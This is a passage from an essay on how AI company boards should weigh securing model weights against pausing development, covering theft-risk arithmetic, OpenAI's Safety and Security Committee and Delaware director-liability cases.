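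Leopold Aschenbrenner made an earlier version of this case in his essay series Situational Awareness. He conceded that a theft of GPT-4 would hardly matter and said the danger lay in later models. The talk on weight security adds that people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be careful with it. After a theft, the developer's safety plans would offer little protection because the thief could ignore them.

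Harjas cites the security firm Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI and says the hackers took control of two employees' accounts in July. That is more serious than access to a customer's chats, and two accounts might be enough to defeat a badly designed two-person rule, but the takeover doesn't show that the hackers could have reached the weights.

One reply to the secure-first argument is that a theft shortens the developer's lead without ending it. The thief needs chips to use the model, and the developer keeps its staff, its computers and its next project. ailabwatch, which favours strong security, estimates that AI able to make a company's employees ten times faster would speed up AI progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labour. A thief with far fewer chips would therefore gain less than the developer, which weakens the secure-first argument, but a large state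 could still gain a lot.

The case against stopping alone is also strong. If a careful company stops, a rival may build the same kind of model with weaker defences, which a thief can steal instead. Suppose each of three companies has a 30% chance of losing its best model this year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If one company makes theft of its model impossible, the chance falls only to 51%. A company that stops may also lose the customers and researchers that gave it influence. Nevo says that heavy spending on security puts a company at a disadvantage if other leading companies don't follow, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its policy.

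However, the three models may not be equally dangerous. If the careful company has the best one, protecting it matters more than the 51% suggests. ailabwatch also notes that a company with unusually strong security might become the US government's preferred supplier.

The size of the lead matters as well. Anthropic argues that stricter export controls and action against distillation could give the United States a lead of 12–24 months by 2028, which it thinks would also help safety talks with Chinese experts. A board can compare what a pause would cost such a lead with what a theft would. Let *L* be the lead in months, *d* the length of the pause, *p* the chance of a theft without the pause and *r* the chance with it. If a theft erases the whole lead, pausing preserves more of it on average when

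(*L* − *d*)(1 − *r*) > *L*(1 − *p*)

With a 12-month lead and a pause that cuts the chance of theft to 10%, a three-month pause is worthwhile if the chance of theft without it is above about 33%, and a six-month pause is worthwhile if that chance is above 55%. The calculation leaves out harm to the public from a stolen model, which would strengthen the case for pausing. It also assumes the worst about what a theft does to the lead, which makes the case look stronger than it may be. Its main use is to show that the two sides disagree about how likely theft is. The more likely someone thinks it is that a state will steal the model, the longer the pause they should accept.

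The pause must also reduce the risk. Stopping training for three months may achieve nothing if the security team needs a new building that will take longer than that to finish. Before approving a pause, the board should see a list of the repairs the company will complete in that time.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures affect the race too little to matter, and that the direction of the effect is uncertain. That is a good answer to a manager who says an audit or a stricter approval rule will let China win. The argument is much less convincing for SL5, which might take a third of the budget and slow every experiment.

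Companies could remove much of the problem by coordinating, if they could check on each other. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes an economic model in which two competing firms, as they develop their technology, raise the chance of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. If each firm can monitor the other precisely enough, both eventually stop development, though each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped.

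Weight theft differs from the disaster in the model because the thief gains from it, but the lesson about monitoring still applies, and AI companies are far from following it. ailabwatch points out that a company can't easily prove its security level to rivals even if it wants to, so each will suspect the others of skimping on security. Boards could help by having the same outside team test several companies under the same rules and share the overall results.

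Some people in the AI industry want coordination. Import AI reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also set out what legislation should contain and described steps the company has taken on its own.

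Some people who want better security also worry that it could concentrate control over AI. At SL5, a small group of vetted people would control a very powerful model on a network that outsiders can't see. If the government supplies the buildings and guards, it may end up controlling the model as well. The speaker in the talk on weight security thinks SL5 is impossible without heavy government involvement, but is "quite worried" about a government monopoly over such a powerful technology.

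Weak security is a poor remedy for abuse of power by a company's leaders, because it leaves power with whoever steals the model. A board can instead require that some of the people with access to the secret work don't report to the chief executive, that outside auditors can inspect it, and that employees have a safe way to report abuse to the directors. These measures add a few insiders and therefore some risk of theft, but leaving the company's leaders unchecked is a larger problem.

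I would not expect a board to stop and wait for SL5 for an ordinary commercial model, and ailabwatch itself said such security was not yet necessary when it made its case. But the secure-first side has the better argument about a model that could take over most AI research. A board should decide before training starts which test results would put a model in that category, because the weights will already exist when the results arrive.

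### Advisers and security clearances

To judge these arguments, directors need advice from people who know how states attack and from people who know how security measures would affect research. The talk on weight security suggests looking in both governments and technology companies, since governments have the best attackers and most of the best defenders work at technology companies. As with auditors, the board should hire these advisers itself and let them speak to staff without management's permission.

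Some of the most useful information is classified, such as which foreign intelligence services are targeting the company. In the United States, a director can get a security clearance only if the government sponsors it, usually because the company does classified work, and normally only citizens qualify. The form asks about debts, relationships and foreign contacts. According to the talk, Chinese state hackers once stole 22 million records of this kind from the US government.

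A cleared director sees only what officials think that director needs to see, and can't repeat it to colleagues without clearances. If only one director has a clearance, the rest may have to vote on that person's word. Having two or three cleared directors is better, as is asking the agency for an unclassified summary that the whole board can discuss. Nevo recommends speeding up clearances for key people in the industry. But a board doesn't need classified information to order the removal of forgotten copies, so it shouldn't delay such steps while waiting for a clearance.

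### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A committee can give security more time than a full board can, but it needs the power to halt company activities. OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. That September, Altman left the committee, and it became independent of management. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer; and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA and US Cyber Command.

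Nakasone's background is unusually relevant because few directors have run the kind of operations that an AI company must defend against. He could recognise a vague answer about state attackers and suggest what to ask next. The danger is that the other members will leave security to him. One former general can't check hundreds of controls, and he wouldn't have learned from attacking networks how much inconvenience researchers will tolerate.

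When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments that its Safety and Security Committee would belong to the non-profit foundation that controls the company, and that the committee could require safeguards up to and including halting a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, is a director of the foundation and not of the company, but he may attend the company's board meetings.

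This authority is real, but it applies only at release, and a thief can steal a model as soon as training saves a usable copy, perhaps months before anyone proposes a release. A board that copies OpenAI's design should also let its committee stop a training run, restrict internal use and block the transfer of weights to a new site. The committee needs its own budget for testers, and management should need the full board's approval to overrule it. Directors can then ask how often the committee has used these powers. If it has never delayed anything, the company may have excellent security, or the committee may be reluctant to oppose management.

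### When directors are liable under Delaware law

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so Delaware's courts decide what their directors owe them. Under the main rule, from the 1996 *Caremark* decision, directors can be personally liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting important risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore serious warnings. Carelessness is not enough, because shareholders have to show bad faith.

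*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of failed board oversight. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell killed three people, and shareholders alleged that the board had no committee, regular schedule or reporting process for food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

Shareholders have had much less success suing directors over hacking. Marriott's directors faced a claim after hackers stole data on as many as 500 million guests from a hotel group the company had bought. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim in 2021, partly because the board had received regular reports on cyber risk. In 2022 the same court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, whose software Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. According to the complaint, the full board had not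 discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack. The judge thought this was poor oversight but not bad faith, since two committees were responsible for cybersecurity and one had received a briefing on it. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the SolarWinds decision.

This should give directors little comfort, because the SolarWinds standard is so low that meeting it is almost no evidence that the weights are safe. An AI company's case could also turn out differently, because a court might well consider the weights as critical to the company as food safety was to Blue Bell.

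The judges in both hacking cases also stressed that the directors had not knowingly let their companies break the law. When those attacks happened, few laws specified how the companies had to protect their systems. SB 53 now requires large AI developers to follow their own frameworks, so shareholders would have a much stronger claim against directors who learned that their company was breaking its framework and did nothing.

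Delaware law gives directors a lot of freedom to take business risks if they inform themselves first. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of other people the company affects. Those directors can therefore justify spending more on security than profit alone would support.

A written record helps show that the directors considered the evidence. But shareholders may later obtain the minutes, and a warning in them that nobody acted on would hurt the directors badly. A board also can't "accept" a breach of the law as it would a business risk. If the company has promised protection in its framework that it doesn't have, the board has to make management fix the protection or correct the promise.
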